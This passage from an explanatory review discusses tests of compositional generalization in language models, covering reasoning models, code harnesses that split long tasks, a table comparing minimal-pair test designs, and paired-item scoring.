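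Reasoning does help in practice. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) tested whether models could write sentences that put given ideas in a required order. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o-mini but still made mistakes. The larger studies of wording provide little evidence about this effect, because GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in Romanou and colleagues' tests and extended reasoning was switched off in the riddle study. Stronger models have since replaced the models tested in both studies.

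A program around the model can also do the combining. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) still describe language models as unreliable at composition. They trained a model to write code that splits a long task into short pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model. After training only on short tasks, this system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long, while the model alone improved less. The code applies the same operation to every piece, so the whole system can be more systematic than the network inside it.

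The table compares the tests with the standard for a controlled minimal pair.

| Test | Are the versions equally hard? | Control for chance in the output | Are discordant pairs counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, new names only | Probably | Most probable answer only | No |
| Arithmetic, new numbers | No, the calculations differ | Most probable answer only | No |
| Search for hard versions | No, numbers change too | Most probable answer only | No |
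| Typos and paraphrases | Paraphrases roughly, typos no | One run | Indirectly, through variance |
| Altered riddles | No, the answers differ | Ten runs | No |

None of these tests fully meets the standard. Changing only the names in an arithmetic problem comes closest, since the answer and the calculation stay the same and using many names averages out the effect of any particular name. However, it lacks repeated runs of identical problems and a count of discordant pairs.

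Scoring both members of a pair together does not show how many pairs a model gets half right. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives six large models credit for an item only when they get both halves right, so guessing would earn 25 per cent. Their average scores were between 81 and 85 per cent in each of four areas, including language and physics. At a score of 83 per cent, the remaining 17 per cent of items could be half right, entirely wrong or any mix of the two.
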